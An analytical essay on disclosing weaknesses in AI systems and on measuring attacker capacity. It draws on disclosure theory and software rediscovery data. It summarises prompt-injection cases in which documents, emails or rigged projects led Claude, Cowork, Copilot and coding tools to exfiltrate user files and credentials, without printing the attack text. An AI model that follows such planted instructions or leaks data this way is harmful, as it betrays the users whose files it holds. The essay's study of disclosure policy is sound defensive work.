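# Evidence on how attackers exploit weaknesses in AI systems, and what its absence does to security decisions

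## What attacker capacity means, and how AI weaknesses differ from software bugs

Researchers who test the security of AI systems regularly find weaknesses and must decide whom to tell. Publishing a weakness lets the maker repair the system and lets users protect themselves, but it also gives the same knowledge to anyone who wants to steal data or do damage. Which effect is larger depends a good deal on *attacker capacity*, which is what an attacker can do with a weakness, given their knowledge, access, skill and resources. People have measured parts of this for ordinary software, but much less of it for AI systems, which include both the classifiers that sort images or files and the language models that write text and act for a user.

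A case from October 2025 shows why it matters. Security researcher Johann Rehberger found a way to make Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant, leak a user's files. Anthropic had recently let Claude run code that could connect to the internet, limited by default to a short list of approved addresses. *Claude Pirate*, a post on Rehberger's blog Embrace The Red, explains that this list still allowed a document with hidden instructions to make Claude send the user's data to an attacker's account. The user only had to ask for a summary of the document. Rehberger reported the flaw on 25 October, and Anthropic replied an hour later that it was out of scope because it concerned model safety, not security. On 30 October Anthropic reversed its decision and said a process error had led it to close the ticket. The post describes how the attack works and how to switch the feature off, but omits the exact text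 that made the attack succeed.

The disclosure was useful to Anthropic, which could close the route, and to users, who could change a setting. It is harder to judge whether the right amount was published, because other people could read it too. If criminals had already worked out the attack, silence would have left only users uninformed. If they had not, withholding the missing text was worthwhile only to the extent that they would struggle to write their own. Rehberger had a little evidence of how hard that was. His attack worked on the first try, then failed for some time because Claude treated the hidden instructions as suspicious, and worked again once he found a way round. But he is an expert, so his experience tells us little about how hard others would find it.

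In January 2026, PromptArmor's *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* showed that Cowork, Anthropic's new assistant for everyday office work, had inherited the same flaw. The security firm published its findings two days after Cowork's release. It said it went public because Anthropic had acknowledged the risk and told users to look out for suspicious actions, so users ought to know what such actions look like. Anthropic then began updating Cowork to restrict access to files, according to TechNadu's *Anthropic Claude Vulnerability Exposes Cowork AI to Data Exfiltration via Prompt Injection*. By then, the mechanism had been public for more than two months. Neither Embrace The Red nor PromptArmor reports any attempt to use it against a real victim in that time.

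### Vulnerabilities, exploits and repairs

A *vulnerability*, or weakness, is a set of conditions or behaviours that lets someone violate a system's security policy, stated or implied. *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems* (Spring, Galyardt and colleagues, 2020) takes this definition from the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University, which handles reports of software flaws. An *exploit* is a working way to use a vulnerability to gain or damage something. A *proof of concept* shows only that someone could use a vulnerability, often under favourable conditions. Rehberger's demonstration, in which he played both thief and victim, was a proof of concept. *Exploitation in the wild* means attackers using a vulnerability against real targets, outside research and testing.

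A *patch* removes a weakness, while a *mitigation* only makes it harder to exploit or less harmful. *Coordinated disclosure* means telling the vendor about a weakness first, and the public after the vendor has had time to prepare a fix.

The disclosure of EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft's office assistant 365 Copilot, followed the standard process for software bugs. *EchoLeak*, by Reddy and Gujral, describes how the flaw let an outsider extract a company's data by sending a single email. The firm Aim Security found it in January 2025, told Microsoft, and published the details in June, after it was fixed, according to SiliconANGLE's *Aim Security details first known AI zero-click exploit targeting Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2025). The flaw has an entry in *CVE*, the public list of identified vulnerabilities, and scored 9.3 on *CVSS*, a scale from 0 to 10 for technical severity. SC Media's *Microsoft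 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration* also reports Microsoft's statement that nobody had exploited it in the wild. Outsiders have little means of checking such a statement because the vendor runs the service and keeps its records.

### The main attacks, and why they are not quite bugs

Five kinds of attack come up again and again:

- *Evasion* alters an input so that a model misjudges it, as when stickers on a stop sign make a car's vision system read a speed limit.
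- *Data poisoning* plants material in the data from which a model learns, so that the finished model behaves as the attacker wants.
- *Model extraction* copies a model, or part of it, by sending it many queries and studying the answers.
- *Prompt injection* hides instructions in material that a language model reads, which the model then follows. The Claude and Copilot attacks were of this kind.
- A *jailbreak* is an input that gets a model to produce what its safeguards are meant to refuse. Here the person typing is usually the attacker, whereas in the Claude and Copilot cases that person was the victim.

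AI products also contain ordinary bugs. TensorFlow, a widely used machine-learning library, has had memory errors, and Spring and colleagues think these can be handled in the usual way because each error affects particular versions of a program that somebody owns. Evasion, however, affects classifiers in general that are trained by gradient descent, the standard procedure for fitting neural networks. Nobody owns gradient descent, so there is no vendor to warn, and there is no list of the products that use it. Perhaps for that reason, academics who study attacks on AI have tended to publish without warning anyone first. Spring and colleagues expected this habit to conflict with the norms of software security.

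That was in 2020. Language-model products do have vendors, and EchoLeak shows that coordinated disclosure can work for them. But the vendor may repair only one route to the weakness, leaving the weakness itself in place. In December 2026 the team that found EchoLeak, now at Cato Networks, published three more ways to steal data from Copilot by email, all of which Microsoft had already patched. Infosecurity Magazine's *Three Zero-Click Vulnerabilities Discovered in Microsoft 365 Copilot* traces all three to Copilot's failure to reliably distinguish untrusted content from legitimate instructions. OpenAI likewise shut down an internal service through which one ChatGPT account could pass instructions to another. Check Point Research, which had found the leak, warned in TechRadar's *A worrying ChatGPT bug let strangers read Gmail messages* that other platforms may share the design. Because a model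 is hard to patch, many "patches" for AI products, by the definitions above, patch the software around the model and only mitigate the weakness inside it.

There is also less agreement about what counts as a vulnerability. The definition depends on a security policy, which for a language model is often vague. Rehberger's first ticket failed for this reason. In a later attack, he got Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, to run an attacker's code in up to 80% of his attempts, and Anthropic told him that the behaviour was working as designed, according to The Next Web's *A researcher hijacked Claude Code*. Help Net Security's *Researchers broke the browsers built into VS Code, Cursor, Copilot, Codex* (2026) reports that the firm Forever Security found that a rigged project could read files across a developer's whole disk. Anthropic and Microsoft declined its reports because the developer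 had first clicked a prompt to trust the project, yet Anthropic accepted a report that another firm filed one day after Forever's. Counts of the AI vulnerabilities that vendors acknowledge therefore partly reflect how vendors decide such cases.

### Five questions about an attacker

Attacker capacity is too broad to measure all at once. It breaks down into five questions, and an attack fails if the answer to any of them is no.

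**Does the attacker know of the weakness?** An attacker may know of a general kind of weakness without knowing a particular way to exploit it. By 2025 anyone who followed the field knew that prompt injection existed, and Anthropic's own documentation warned that outsiders could trick Claude into sending data away, but the particular route through the approved addresses was new. In writing on disclosure, *counterfactual possession* means that an attacker or defender would have the knowledge even if nobody published it. Publication helps attackers only to the extent that they would otherwise lack the knowledge.

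**Can an attacker reach the system?** Researchers distinguish *full access*, where the attacker has the model itself and can inspect its parts, from *query access*, where the attacker can only send inputs and see outputs. Attacks are easier with full access, but Spring and colleagues report that query access is often enough, and that in special cases an attacker can rebuild the whole model from its outputs. With assistants, the more practical question is how an attacker can get text to the model. For Copilot, sending an employee an email was enough, even if the employee never opened it. Forever's attack on coding tools worked only if a developer opened the attacker's project and clicked a link.

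**Do they have the skill?** *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018) describes openness as a range, from a vague description of an achievement, through pseudocode, to source code, trained models and tutorials. The more a researcher shares, the less skill and computing power someone else needs to reproduce the result. This is also why security researchers often publish a proof of concept but withhold the full exploit. An attacker's *absorption capacity*, the ability to understand published knowledge and put it to use, determines how much detail they need. That capacity can grow with the help of AI. The Cato researchers used AI agents to write and test their malicious prompts, and attackers could use the same method.

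**Can they make enough attempts?** Attacks on language models often work only some of the time, so researchers report an *attack success rate*, the share of attempts in a test that achieve the attack's stated goal. Even at a low rate, an attacker who can keep trying may be likely to succeed. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. At a success rate of 1%, a hundred attempts give a chance of about 63%, and three hundred give about 95%. Whether the attacker can make three hundred attempts depends on what each one costs and on whether the defender notices the failures and blocks the account. The independence assumption can overstate the attacker's chances, since a prompt that fails once may well keep failing.

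**Does success serve the attacker's goals?** Spring and colleagues point out that stickers on stop signs were not a machine-learning vulnerability before self-driving cars existed. The mathematics was the same, but causing a misreading helped no one. Forever's test, by contrast, collected login keys and developer tokens, which have obvious uses for a thief. But a thief who can get the same credentials with an ordinary fraudulent email has no reason to learn about language models.

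Publishing a weakness mainly affects attackers' knowledge, skill and costs. It seldom gives them access or a motive they lacked. Publishing the details therefore does little harm if attackers can't reach the system or have no reason to attack it, but it may do a lot if they lack only the knowledge of a method they could easily apply. A finding about attackers helps with a disclosure decision when it shows which of these obstacles is holding them back.

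The standard classification of AI attacks was built to name them, so forecasting who will carry them out requires other information. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, sorts attacks by the type of system, the stage of its life cycle, and the attacker's goals, knowledge, capabilities and access. It has no separate heading for skill or budget. "Knowledge" covers what the attacker knows about how the model learns, not whether the attacker has heard of a weakness.

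### Declared and observed threat models

That other information is scarce partly because of how the research field works. A *threat model* describes what an adversary can and wants to do, but Spring and colleagues noticed that two communities use the phrase differently. People who defend working systems investigate what attackers have done or can in fact do, and the result is an *observed threat model*. Researchers on AI attacks follow the mathematical cryptographers and state an assumption in advance, which is a *declared threat model*.

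The most popular declared threat model concerns evasion. In this model, a classifier f correctly labels an input x, such as a photograph. The attacker may add a change δ whose size, ‖δ‖, is at most some small number ε, and wins if f labels x + δ incorrectly. Researchers can measure size in several ways; on one common measure, no single pixel may change by more than ε.

Working like this makes the problem tractable and reveals basic properties of the models. It also lets laboratories that adopt the same rule compare their defences. A proof that no change within the limit will fool the classifier holds against every attacker who stays within it, however skilled or rich, so nobody needs to find out what attackers are like.

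The assumption that an attacker will stay within ε is questionable. Spring and colleagues observe that computer permissions are often all or nothing. An attacker who can alter a file at all can usually alter it as much as they like, and has little obvious reason to stop at ε. Some researchers study more realistic cases, such as stickers on physical objects, poisoned training data and backdoors in models that anyone can download, but they were a minority in 2020.

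Of the five questions, a declared threat model settles those about knowledge and access by assumption. It usually omits skill and money, and it assumes that the attacker wants to succeed. It is therefore a sound basis for testing whether an attack is possible but a poor one for predicting whether anyone will attempt it. The demonstrations against Claude and Copilot are far more realistic than pixel changes because they ran against real products, but their attacker is still assumed. When Vassilev and colleagues write that such attacks "have been demonstrated under real-world conditions", this is evidence that the attacks are possible, not that real attackers will attempt them.

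Threat models based on observed attackers are much harder to obtain than those a researcher assumes. Observing an attacker requires logs, a victim who noticed the attack, and usually permission to talk about it. Spring and colleagues remark that even in ordinary software, it is exceedingly difficult to know which vulnerability an adversary used, because criminals can rent exploits and attack tools as a service.

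### The question as of 2018

Brundage and colleagues had asked for this kind of evidence two years before Spring and colleagues wrote. In an appendix of questions for further research, they discuss disclosing "AI 0-days". A *0-day* is a vulnerability that is not yet public, so defenders have had zero days to prepare for it. Brundage and colleagues ask which empirical findings about AI could inform a disclosure policy, as historical trends in 0-day discoveries and exploitation rates inform the debate about software. For example, if other people soon rediscover most secret flaws, keeping them secret gives defenders little extra time. Publishing flaws is also less harmful than people fear if attackers use only a small share of those that become public. The appendix also covers what skills it takes to undermine AI systems and how those skills are distributed.

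It also raises the possibility that people should presume AI systems vulnerable until someone proves them secure. Much of this evidence would then be unnecessary, and so would telling vendors privately about each new flaw. This is partly right, since anyone who has read the warnings should expect that another assistant may obey a malicious document. But a user can't tell from a general presumption which setting to change. Rehberger complained that users might assume the default list of approved addresses was safe, and someone who accepted every general warning about prompt injection could still make that mistake. His finding was useful to defenders because it was specific, which would also have made it useful to an attacker.

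## Theory: when disclosure helps defenders more than attackers

Legal scholars and political scientists studied who gains from a published weakness long before AI assistants became a concern. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) is the fullest treatment for AI. In international relations, the "offence-defence balance" means how easy attacking is compared with defending. Shevlane and Dafoe apply the term to a piece of knowledge and ask how much it would help each side.

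Shevlane and Dafoe wrote after a dispute over GPT-2, a text-generating model. In February 2019 OpenAI withheld the larger versions because it feared people would use them to mass-produce fake news and fake reviews. It called this an experiment in "responsible disclosure", a term from software security. Its critics also drew on software security. A team at the University of Washington built a fake-news generator called Grover and published the code, arguing that malicious people could easily build their own and that defenders needed to study the attack. Two Brown University students replicated GPT-2, and one of them pointed out that software researchers often delay publication by only about a month, whereas OpenAI had waited several. Shevlane and Dafoe thought these arguments often made sense for software bugs, but that AI researchers had borrowed them without checking whether they held for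 AI.

They focus on the misuse of AI research, such as cloning a voice to commit fraud, rather than attacks on AI systems. The factors they list apply to both, but can lead to different answers about disclosure.

### What attackers gain

Attackers might learn of a weakness even if it is never published (counterfactual possession), for example by discovering it themselves or hearing of it from another attacker. Shevlane and Dafoe warn against judging how likely this is by considering only the most capable attackers. A state that runs disinformation campaigns may employ people who could do the research unaided, but many other wrongdoers have less talent and computing power, and they can also read what is published.

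Shevlane and Dafoe say that researchers deciding whether to publish should give no weight to the chance that someone else will publish the same thing, though people often cite it as a reason to go ahead. Researchers should instead ask, "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?" Shevlane and Dafoe don't defend this rule at length, but an example shows why someone might want it. Suppose ten teams find the same dangerous attack and all would prefer that it stayed secret. Each team reasons that one of the other nine will publish, so its own silence would achieve nothing, and all ten publish. Each team's prediction comes true only because the others reasoned the same way. A norm for the whole field could prevent this.

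The rule is more convincing for choosing a norm than for making a single decision. If a rival's paper is certain to come out on Friday, keeping quiet until Monday protects nobody. Shevlane and Dafoe also exclude the argument that a publication adds only a little to what is already in print, and this is harder to accept. When PromptArmor published its attack on Cowork, Rehberger's account of the mechanism was already public. An estimate of what attackers know should include those who had learned the mechanism from that account, whatever norm PromptArmor followed. Still, a series of papers that each add only a little can together provide a recipe.

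Shevlane and Dafoe also divide absorption capacity into parts. Attackers have to find the research, understand it, and obtain whatever it leaves out, which may be nothing or may include a laboratory and years of experience. Defensive research can sometimes help them directly, since anyone with a copy of a detector can practise evading it. When Grover's makers filtered its fake articles through their own detector, the articles that got through were harder to detect, unless the makers then trained the detector on many of them.

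Publication therefore most helps attackers who are skilled enough to apply a finding but not to make it. Shevlane and Dafoe call this the "Goldilocks zone" of capability. Less capable attackers can't use the finding, and more capable ones would probably have made it themselves. The zone extends to more capable attackers if only a handful of the world's best scientists could have made the discovery, because then hardly any attacker would have found it independently. It extends to less capable attackers if the publication includes a working exploit that a novice can run.

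The parts of a publication can help different people. The idea helps skilled attackers who were close to working it out themselves, code helps less skilled ones, and a trained model helps those who couldn't afford to train their own. Researchers can therefore choose, to some extent, whom to help by choosing what to publish. Rehberger described his attack but left out the exact text, which withheld the attack from people who could only have copied it. Shevlane and Dafoe draw the zone as a curve without numbers, and they don't say where its edges lie for prompt injection or any other attack on AI.

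### What defenders gain

Defenders may also have the knowledge already. Shevlane and Dafoe observe that defenders are sometimes large technology companies, such as Facebook, whose many AI researchers may be more likely than any attacker to make a discovery unaided. Attackers would then learn more from publication than defenders would. But when the weakness is in an AI product, the defenders also include the vendor's customers, who may know much less than the vendor, as they did about Claude's list of approved addresses.

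Once defenders know about a weakness, the benefit of disclosure depends on how many people work on a solution, whether a good one exists, and how easily it can be distributed. Disclosure helps defenders a lot in ordinary software, because a vendor can often write a patch within weeks, and the patch removes the flaw completely and installs automatically. It helps much less with locks. In 2003 a researcher showed how to work out a building's master key from one of its ordinary keys. The only complete remedy was to stop using master keys, which meant changing locks by hand in buildings all over the world. Locksmiths accused the researcher of being irresponsible, though publishing such findings was normal in his own field, computer security. Disclosure helps defenders even less in nuclear engineering, where a blueprint for a uranium centrifuge helps a country build a bomb without helping its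 neighbours build better bunkers.

Shevlane and Dafoe compare AI research more closely to research on locks than to research on software, because the weaknesses it exposes can be hard to fix. In one of their cases, criminals used synthetic speech to impersonate a chief executive on the telephone. This exploited people's habit of recognising each other by voice, which no vendor can patch. Even a good detector of fake voices might have to monitor everyone's calls, and would sometimes flag real voices as fake. They tentatively conclude that publishing AI research does more harm than good to security "in a significant fraction of cases", and does so more often than publishing software flaws.

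That conclusion carries over only partly to attacks on AI systems. The vendor of a hosted assistant can change it for every customer at once, so a fix is easy to distribute. But a complete fix is often missing, as Microsoft's successive repairs to Copilot suggest. If people have downloaded the model, the vendor can't be sure of reaching them. *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence* (Corsi, Kilian and Mallah, 2024) treats how a developer releases a model, and how easily others can modify it, as factors in their own right, and describes the overall balance between attack and defence in AI as still unclear.

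### Swire on secrecy and repeated attacks

The number of attackers who already know about a weakness is the hardest of these factors to judge from outside. Peter Swire, an American law professor, offered a way to think about it in *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security* (2001). Programmers say there is no security through obscurity, while soldiers have long relied on hiding things. Swire explained the difference with a pit covered in leaves. The pit may well catch the first trespasser, but it won't catch him again, or his friends if he manages to tell them where it is. Secrecy therefore protects well against a first attack but poorly against repeated ones, and attackers can easily try firewalls, mass-market software and encryption again and again.

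A defender who relies on hidden pits can win back some of the advantage by digging new ones and filling in old ones between attacks, so that what attackers have learned is no longer useful. Hidden cameras stay useful for longer, because an intruder can walk past one many times without noticing it. AI vendors can do something similar by repeatedly changing the model or its filters, which is like moving the pits, and by quietly recording suspicious prompts, which is like using a hidden camera.

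In an exchange on the Full Disclosure mailing list, Aitel (2004) objected that an attacker can run any program as many times as necessary. Swire replied that this isn't true when the program runs on someone else's system and the attacker doesn't have continuous access. Many language models now run this way, and their vendors can limit queries and close accounts. But this only partly protects a secret, because someone who wants to attack a company's assistant can often buy the same product and practise on it in private, as Rehberger did. A model that anyone can download lacks even this protection.

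*A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* (Swire, 2004) presents this idea as a grid, which classifies cases by how much disclosure helps attackers and how much it helps defenders. With open-source software, disclosure helps attackers little and defenders a lot, while with military secrets it does the reverse. Swire calls the case where it helps both sides a lot information sharing. When it helps neither much, the information is in effect already in the public domain. As Shostack + Friends' *Swire on Disclosure* (2004) pointed out, the entries are only "high" and "low". The grid therefore can't settle cases of information sharing, where both are high, and many AI weaknesses fall into that category.

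Byrden (2004) made a different complaint, that Swire wrote as if disclosure had to include every detail. This criticism is fair, since withholding the exploit may move a finding from one part of the grid to another. Swire is more helpful on who needs the information. He concluded that disclosure helps defenders most when there are many outside users, no way to reach only the friendly ones, and no authority that can put defences in place. An AI vendor has that authority over its own servers, but not over its customers' settings or what they give the assistant to read.

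### Shapiro and Siegel on when to release information

Working out when disclosure helps defenders more than attackers requires a model that can compare the two effects. *Is this Paper Dangerous?* (Shapiro and Siegel, 2010) presents such models for a government that holds information that might help terrorists. The models use game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose outcome depends on what an opponent does.

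In the model, the government searches for weak points to defend while terrorists search for weak points to attack. If the government releases general information, such as data on the electricity grid, both find weak points faster. The terrorists may find a better target if they keep looking, but looking costs them money and gives the government time to repair what they might have attacked. Eventually they attack the best target they have found. If the government searches much faster than the terrorists, they gain too little from a long search, so they attack early and seldom hit anything very valuable. If the terrorists search much faster, any release of information makes things worse for the government. Between these extremes, the government gains more from releasing information the greater its advantage over the terrorists in using it.

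Publishing a weakness is much less dangerous when the remedy still works against attackers who know about it. One of Shapiro and Siegel's examples illustrates this, and it is close to an evasion attack on a classifier. The United States checked visitors' fingerprints against those of known terrorists. Wein and Baveja used published data on fingerprint readers to show that a terrorist could escape recognition by reducing the quality of his prints, which the programme's managers had never considered. They also found that taking prints from more fingers when a visitor's prints were poor would help, even if terrorists knew exactly how the system worked.

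Shapiro and Siegel then consider weaknesses that the government already knows about. Releasing information about a target makes terrorists more likely to learn of it, but often makes an attack on it less likely to succeed. The government should release the information if it thinks the chance that terrorists already know it is above a certain threshold, which is lower when openness greatly improves the defences. To estimate that chance, Shapiro and Siegel suggest asking whether anyone can observe the weakness, as they can with trains carrying dangerous chemicals close to the US Capitol, and then searching the internet for it. If airport swabs missed some class of explosive, discovering this would take substantial research, so a government that knew should keep it secret.

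Shapiro and Siegel lean towards openness because they think society has far more analytical ability than a terrorist group. That is plausible for small cells in hiding, but people who attack AI systems are more varied. Many can do it from home with an ordinary account and swap methods freely, and some have help from AI agents. Shapiro and Siegel's threshold applies to these attackers too, but the assumption that defenders are far better at using information needs separate evidence in this case.

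### A worked illustration

The following calculation illustrates the trade-off with a single weakness and a fixed number of would-be attackers. It does not come from any of the works above, and its numbers are invented.

Suppose a share q of would-be attackers already has the knowledge, and a share a of the rest could use it if someone published it. Shevlane and Dafoe's Goldilocks zone then contains a share (1 − q)a of all would-be attackers. Disclosure also prompts mitigations that stop a share m of attacks. Without disclosure, nobody mitigates the weakness, and everyone who has the knowledge attacks successfully.

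Without disclosure, the share of would-be attackers who succeed is q. With disclosure, it is

(1 − m)(q + (1 − q)a).

Disclosure reduces attacks only if this is smaller than q, and rearranging gives

m > (1 − q)a / (q + (1 − q)a).

The fraction is the number of newcomers divided by the number of people who could attack after publication, including them. For disclosure to help defenders more than attackers, mitigations therefore have to stop a larger share of attacks than newcomers would account for.

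Let a be 0.2, meaning that one in five of those who lack the knowledge could use it. The table compares a weakness that 30% of would-be attackers already know with one that 2% know. The last three columns show the share of would-be attackers who succeed.

| Already know (q) | Mitigation needed (m) | No disclosure | Disclosure, 50% mitigation | Disclosure, 95% patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 32% | 30% | 22% | 2.2% |
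| 2% | 91% | 2% | 10.8% | 1.1% |

A patch that stops 95% of attacks favours disclosure whether the weakness is well known or little known. A mitigation that stops only 50% favours disclosure only if the weakness is well known. If it is little known, disclosure makes successful attacks more than five times as common, because nearly everyone who can then attack learned how from the publication. An argument for disclosure that works for software bugs, which often have complete patches, can therefore fail for a language model.

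The formula also works the other way round. For a given mitigation, disclosure reduces attacks if

q > a(1 − m) / (m + a(1 − m)).

With a 50% mitigation, more than about 17% of would-be attackers must already know about the weakness for disclosure to help defenders more than attackers. With a 95% patch, about 1% is enough. This simple threshold is related to Shapiro and Siegel's, and both fall as the defensive gain rises.

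Suppose a researcher can hope for only the 50% mitigation and thinks the two values of q are equally likely. The expected share of successful attackers is almost the same either way: (0.30 + 0.02)/2 = 0.16 if nobody discloses, and (0.22 + 0.108)/2 = 0.164 with disclosure. But if the researcher could find out q first, they would disclose the weakness if it was already well known to attackers and keep quiet if it wasn't, and the expected share would be (0.22 + 0.02)/2 = 0.12. Finding out how many attackers already know would therefore reduce the expected loss by a quarter compared with never disclosing.

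This example shows research on attackers at its most valuable, because knowing q is worth most when a mitigation is about 50% effective. With a 95% effective patch, the researcher should disclose whatever q is, so a study of what attackers know would not change the decision. Knowing q is valuable only when m lies between the two thresholds, here 32% and 91%. Many mitigations for AI weaknesses may well fall in that range, though the figures vendors publish can make it hard to tell.

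Laboratories usually report the share of *attempts* a mitigation stops, whereas m is the share of *attackers* it stops. Suppose a filter cuts the success rate of each attempt by 90%, from 10% to 1%. If attempts are independent, an attacker who makes 300 of them succeeds almost certainly without the filter and about 95% of the time with it, so m is only about 5%. For an attacker limited to ten attempts, the filter cuts the chance of success from 65% to 10%, so m is about 85%. The filter could therefore justify publication if the vendor blocks accounts quickly, but not if attackers can practise in private.

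Attackers' use of AI could push the decision either way. Tools that help people find weaknesses raise q, which lowers the mitigation required for disclosure, while tools that turn a published description into a working exploit raise a, which increases it. With q at 2%, raising a from 0.2 to 0.6 increases the required mitigation from 91% to 97%. If q also rises to 30%, the required mitigation falls to 58%.

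### Telling only the vendor

If a researcher tells only the vendor, and the vendor keeps the secret, no newcomers learn of the attack, so a is 0. The threshold is then also 0, and any mitigation reduces attacks. With a 50% mitigation, the share of successful attackers falls from 30% to 15% for the well-known weakness and from 2% to 1% for the other. Both shares are lower than with publication, which makes private reporting attractive.

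Publication should have to beat private reporting, not only silence. If a private report would lead to a 50% mitigation, publishing is better only if it would lead to one of more than 66% for the well-known weakness, or 95% for the little-known one. Publishing may sometimes achieve this, because users can then act too, and because a vendor may reject a private report, as Anthropic at first rejected Rehberger's. Shapiro and Siegel describe a similar problem with nuclear power plants. After the attacks of September 2001, the US regulator revised the list of threats that commercial plants must be able to defeat. It left out some weapons identified as threats in intelligence assessments, because the industry thought the defences too expensive. Shapiro and Siegel argue that public exposure can push private owners to spend more on protection.

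The details of a private report may also leak. If there is a 10% chance that they reach every would-be attacker after the mitigation is in place, the vendor's mitigation must stop about 4% of attacks for a private report to be better than silence for the well-known weakness, and about 49% for the little-known one. A leak before the mitigation is in place is worse. Until the mitigation arrives, the share of attackers who succeed rises from 30% to 44% for the well-known weakness, and from 2% to almost 22% for the little-known one. A leak does the most damage when few attackers already knew the details, which is also when keeping them secret was most valuable.

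Shapiro and Siegel doubt that selective sharing can always replace openness, because the holder of the information has to know which experts could use it and what they need, and each new recipient adds some risk. Choosing recipients is much harder for evasion, where there is no obvious recipient, than for a flaw in one company's assistant, which can be reported to that company.

### What the illustration leaves out

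The most serious omission is time. Suppose attacks would be spread evenly over a hundred days, a researcher publishes on the first day, and a 95% patch arrives thirty days later. The patch stops only about two-thirds of the attacks, which is enough for the well-known weakness but far short of the 91% required for the little-known one. Coordinated disclosure avoids this gap between publication and patch. *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks*, a study of ordinary software, found that attacks spread sooner and more widely after full disclosure than after limited disclosure, so the gap can matter in practice.

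Staying silent becomes riskier over time, because other attackers may find the weakness. This is one reason researchers have tried to measure how often people rediscover software flaws. But publication can't be undone, so when publishing and staying silent look as close as 0.16 and 0.164, a researcher who can still publish later has a reason to wait while looking for better evidence.

Attackers also differ in how much harm they do. If those who already know about the little-known weakness are professionals who each do ten times as much damage as a newcomer, the mitigation needed drops from 91% to about 49%, because stopping a professional prevents more harm. If newcomers are more reckless, the mitigation needed rises. The number of attackers can also change. Publicity may attract people who had never thought of attacking an AI system, while news that a vendor is watching for an attack may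 deter others. Swire discusses such deterrence as one effect of disclosure. Attackers who find one product repaired may also move to another. In Shapiro and Siegel's model with several targets, this can be a reason not to disclose a weakness if the likely alternative target is more valuable.

The people who decide whether to disclose also have their own interests. Swire's later *A Theory of Disclosure for Security and Competitive Reasons* separates the effect of disclosure on security from its effect on a company's competitive position, which may gain from secrecy that protects a trade secret or from openness that attracts customers. Officials who expect blame for publishing have a reason to keep quiet even when publishing would be safer. Of the 186 American homeland security officials whom Shapiro and Siegel surveyed, 79% thought terrorist groups knew more about potential targets than in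 2000, and 97% thought governments spent more on protection. According to the theory, both changes should favour openness, but 67% reported more secrecy. More than half thought a political backlash very likely if they released information about a vulnerability and someone then attacked it. The respondents were alumni of a single training programme and were giving opinions, so the survey can't show that the secrecy was a mistake.

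Besides helping to stop the attack in question, publication advances research and lets outsiders hold companies to account. Some people also hope that embarrassment will make vendors build safer products, but *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea*, a paper on ordinary software, reports no good empirical data for such an effect and some anecdotes against it. Shevlane and Dafoe deliberately leave the wider benefits out of their framework, but accept that these benefits may justify a publication that does some harm to security.

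The table lists what someone needs to know to make the decision well. The first three rows are the variables in the formula, and the others correct for its simplifications.

| Quantity | Why it matters | What could measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Share of would-be attackers who already know (q) | If few know, publication creates most of the attackers | Attacks that predate publication; how often separate teams find the same weakness |
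| Share of the others who could use the finding (a), at each level of detail | It determines how many newcomers publication adds, and what is worth withholding | Experiments that give people of different skill more or less detail |
| Share of attackers that mitigations stop after publication (m) | It must exceed the newcomers' share of attacks | Tests against attackers who adapt and keep trying; data on how many users apply the mitigation |
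| Share that the vendor would stop after a private report | Publication has to improve on this, not only on silence | Vendors' records of reports and repairs |
| Chance and timing of a leak | A leak adds newcomers, perhaps before any mitigation exists | Histories of earlier private reports |
| How quickly attackers and defenders act | A good patch that comes late may stop too few attacks | Dates of publication, first attack and repair |
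| Number of would-be attackers, and how publicity changes it | Publication may attract some people and deter others | Observation of deployed systems before and after a disclosure |
| Harm that experienced attackers and newcomers each do | Counting attacks can mislead if some do far more damage | Investigations of real incidents |
| Whether attackers who fail move to other targets | A repair may shift harm instead of preventing it | Attacks on similar products after a repair |
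| Benefits and costs beyond security | They may outweigh a small loss of security | Partly a matter of judgement |

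## The comparison case: what has been measured for ordinary software

Researchers have been able to measure several of these quantities for ordinary software because the industry keeps records they can count. Publicly known flaws get CVE numbers, vendors log who reported each bug and when, and antivirus programs report what they catch on millions of computers. None of these records covers everything attackers know or do in secret, so each measurement needs an argument about what it misses.

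### How often two parties find the same flaw

Heartbleed, a flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL, had been in the code for years when Neel Mehta of Google and the Finnish firm Codenomicon independently found it within days of each other in April 2014. If such coincidences are common, someone who keeps a flaw secret is probably not the only one who knows about it.

Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017), in *Taking Stock*, tried to measure how often flaws are rediscovered. They used the bug records of four open-source products and counted a flaw as rediscovered if a second, separate party had also reported it. They included only serious flaws, mostly those rated high or critical.

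| Software | Period | Flaws | Also reported by a second party | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome | 2009–2017 | 1,798 | 195 | 10.8% |
| Android | 2015–2016 | 352 | 77 | 21.9% |
| Firefox | 2012–2016 | 472 | 66 | 14.0% |
| OpenSSL | 2014–2016 | 57 | 2 | 3.5% |
| All | 2009–2017 | 2,679 | 340 | 12.7% |

In Chrome and Android, more than 60% of the rediscoveries came within a month of the first report. This is partly because people have little reason to report a flaw once the vendor has published a patch, so the records include second finders only if they report it before then. In open-source projects, the patch can come as little as a week after the first report. The records also leave out criminals, who don't report the flaws they find, and second reports that vendors forget to record. For example, OpenSSL credits only Mehta with finding Heartbleed, so the count omits the best-known rediscovery.

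Herr and colleagues therefore think their rates are probably too low, though some errors push them up. Bounty hunters sometimes submit one bug under several names to collect more money. The first version of the paper also counted duplicates that Google's automated testing system had generated by itself. Removing these and adding newly available records lowered the rates for Chrome and Firefox by about three percentage points.

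Ablon and Bogart (2017), in *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, found a much lower figure using a more unusual source. A private group of exploit developers, which they call BUSBY, gave them data on 207 exploits from 2002 to 2016. Ablon and Bogart believe the collection resembles what a sophisticated state might hold. They checked which of the underlying flaws outsiders had since found and disclosed, and removed those from the stock at the end of each period. The median share disclosed was 0.87% for 90-day periods and 5.76% for one-year periods, while about 40% was disclosed over the whole fourteen years. Because the figure depends so heavily on the period, people arguing for or against secrecy can choose a period that supports their case.

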